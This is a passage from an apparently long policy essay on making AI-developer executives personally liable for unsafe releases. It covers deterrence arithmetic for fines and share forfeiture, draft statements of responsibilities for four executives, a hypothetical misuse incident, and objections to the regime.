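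Even the last combination falls short of the $50 million gain. It would be enough if the chance of being penalised rose above one in eight, and losing the shares alone would be enough if that chance rose above one in five. Forfeiture has an advantage because a board can cancel shares faster than a regulator can prove a breach. British firms, for example, cut bonuses far more often than they reported breaches of conduct rules. But the board may have wanted the launch too, so a regulator may need the power to order the forfeiture.

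A prison sentence is hard to value in dollars. A one-in-ten chance of prison deters anyone who would refuse to serve the sentence for $500 million, which probably includes most rich people if the sentence is several years. But prosecutors have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. If the chance of conviction is one in 200, the figure rises to $10 billion, and the threat looks remote.

The fines in AI laws are far too small to influence this executive. An executive who owns 1% of a company bears $10,000 of a $1 million fine under SB 53. New York's penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. A federal draft from June allowed fines of up to $1 million a day (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Sixty days at the maximum would cost the same executive $600,000.

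The calculation overstates the penalty needed in one respect, because people usually fear ruin more than they value an equal gain. Suppose the shares are everything the executive owns, and each doubling of wealth matters equally to them. A one in ten chance of losing about $223 million, which would leave $27 million, is then enough to cancel the attraction of the extra $50 million. The same chance of losing all the shares would therefore deter this person, but not someone who considered only the average outcome.

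It also leaves out delay. The PRA fined TSB's technology chief five years after the failure, and an executive who discounts the future at 10% a year would treat $500 million in five years as $310 million now. Who pays the fine also matters. The FCA bars firms from paying or insuring the fines it imposes on individuals, but Delaware companies can often reimburse officers who acted in good faith.

The most serious omission is that the executive, like the auditors in the accounting experiments, may sincerely believe the convenient answer. In that case a penalty, however large, can help only if it persuades the executive beforehand to leave decisions about reruns to someone who owns no shares.

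A company can also reduce the research chief's gain from shipping on time. If the board promised to cover 80% of what the chief would lose from a justified delay, that gain would fall to $10 million, and a one in ten chance of losing $100 million would offset it. This is easier than finding a way to fine someone $500 million. It would cost the shareholders $40 million, though, and the board would have to be sure the delay was justified.

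### Four draft statements of responsibilities

A developer could write British-style statements of responsibilities without waiting for a regulator. In the release case, they might look like this:

| Executive | Answers for | Must do |
|---|---|---|
| Research chief | The quality of the tests for dangerous capabilities, including the time, tools and attempts that testers get | Send the full test log, with every rerun and the reason for it, to the safety executive |
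| Safety executive | The thresholds, their safety margins and any exceptions | Choose two tests at random and have outsiders repeat them; hold a release when the evidence is inadequate |
| Product chief | The protections that ship with the model, and monitoring for misuse | Restrict the model within a day of finding serious misuse |
| Chief executive | The decision to release, the date, and the resources the other three get | Give written reasons for overruling a hold, and send every objection to the board's safety committee before launch |

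Now suppose the company releases the model on time. Ten weeks later it finds that a customer has used the model, with its search tool on, to plan work on a dangerous pathogen. The police intervene and nobody is hurt. When the company repeats the laboratory-planning test with the search tool on, the model scores 66%.

The investigators begin with the research chief. The evaluators had one week and gave the model one attempt at each task. When they asked for another month, the chief refused, giving the written reason that more attempts would add little. The chief had no evidence for that, so the refusal looks like a failure to take reasonable steps.

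The safety executive chose two of the company's ten tests to repeat, and the laboratory-planning test wasn't one of them. That was bad luck, since a random choice of two would miss any particular test 80% of the time. The missing margin is harder to excuse, because the safety executive was responsible for margins and knew the test could be off by four points, but neither wrote a margin into the framework nor held the release. If the chief executive had refused a written proposal for a margin in the spring, most of the blame would shift to them.

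The product chief's monitoring system flagged the customer in the third week, but nobody read the alert for seven weeks because two of the team's five posts were vacant. The product chief had asked for money to fill them, and the chief executive had refused. The chief executive therefore has to explain the understaffing, and also why they made the release decision without knowing about the evaluators' objection, unless the research chief hid the objection from them.

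The evaluators tested the model without its search tool because the product team added the tool six days before launch, after testing had finished. The research chief answered for the tests and the product chief for the protections, but no statement covered changes to the model between testing and release. The heads of claims, complaints and pricing at the insurer had the same problem with a supplier's overnight update. The draft needs another line, probably in the product chief's statement, barring changes to a tested model or its tools without the research chief's written agreement that the test results still apply.

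Executives would have a reason to negotiate narrow statements, and each time they narrowed one, they could open a gap like this one. Testing the drafts against an imagined accident before anyone signs them is an easy way to find the gaps. The board's committee should run the test, because each of the four executives would benefit from leaving a gap in their own area.

### Objections to personal liability at AI developers

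The harm from an advanced model could be far larger than anything an executive can pay for. The July text of the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) refers to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But a penalty can deter an executive without matching the harm, as long as it outweighs what the executive gains by being careless, so the $500 million figure would be the same whether the model injured 50 people or 50,000. Compensating the victims is a separate problem for the company's liability and insurance to solve.

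The objection is stronger on timing, because punishment after a catastrophe doesn't help the people who were hurt, and rare disasters give regulators few chances to show that they will enforce the rules. Regulators can avoid both problems by punishing careless steps, such as an untested change or an undisclosed rerun, whether or not harm follows. California can already fine a developer that breaks its own framework, even if no one has been injured. Careless steps are also far more common than disasters, so a regulator that looks for them can make a penalty much more likely than if it waited for accidents.

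Executives who fear investigation may stop writing things down. They can settle difficult questions by phone and discourage evaluators from sending frank emails. Uber's security chief was convicted of concealing a data breach, but it is very hard to prosecute someone over an unrecorded conversation. AI developers have one advantage over banks because their computers can log every test run automatically, and a rule could forbid deleting those logs.

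For other records, lawmakers could revive a small part of the presumption that Britain abandoned. If a required record were missing, the executive would have to prove that he or she took reasonable steps. This would make a missing record riskier for an executive than a frank one. Staff might still produce long documents that list every risk and give no view on any of them.

Talented people might leave for countries without personal liability. Most British financial firms said that Britain's accountability regime hadn't made senior posts hard to fill, though AI researchers have more choices than bank managers, and some could start a company elsewhere. But the rules would cover only a handful of executives at each developer, so most researchers would face no new liability. Lawmakers can also tie duties to where a company sells its models, so that moving executives abroad wouldn't free it from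 them. The EU's AI Act does this, and New York's disclosure duty applies to companies that deploy a frontier model in the state.

This answer fails when the company itself leaves the market or was never in it. No American regulator could ban a research chief from working for a developer in a country that doesn't cooperate. A company could also name a compliant junior executive in the regulated country while others made the real decisions elsewhere. British regulators can refuse an applicant who lacks real authority, which is another reason approval of appointments matters.

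The last objection is that a personal regime would punish honest mistakes, which are common in a field this new. Anthropic withdrew its first account of its models' break-ins within six weeks. An executive personally liable for that account might have published less or left it uncorrected. The British test rules out hindsight, and SB 53 exempts statements about risk that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds, but neither protects an executive from years of investigation.

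Punishing careful people also weakens deterrence. If careful executives face a 2% chance of the penalty and reckless ones 10%, being careful lowers that chance by only eight percentage points. In the example above, the penalty would have to rise from $500 million to $625 million to have the same effect. A regulator that can't distinguish carelessness from bad luck should therefore spend money on better investigation before asking for bigger fines.

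In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid an FAA penalty, as long as there was no crime or accident. A similar rule for AI could protect an executive who reports a flawed test within, say, ten days of learning about it. The rule would have to exclude deliberate concealment, and it should stop protecting executives who repeatedly report the same fault. A research chief who discovered after launch that the evaluators had left the search tool out of the tests would then have a good reason to tell the regulator that week.
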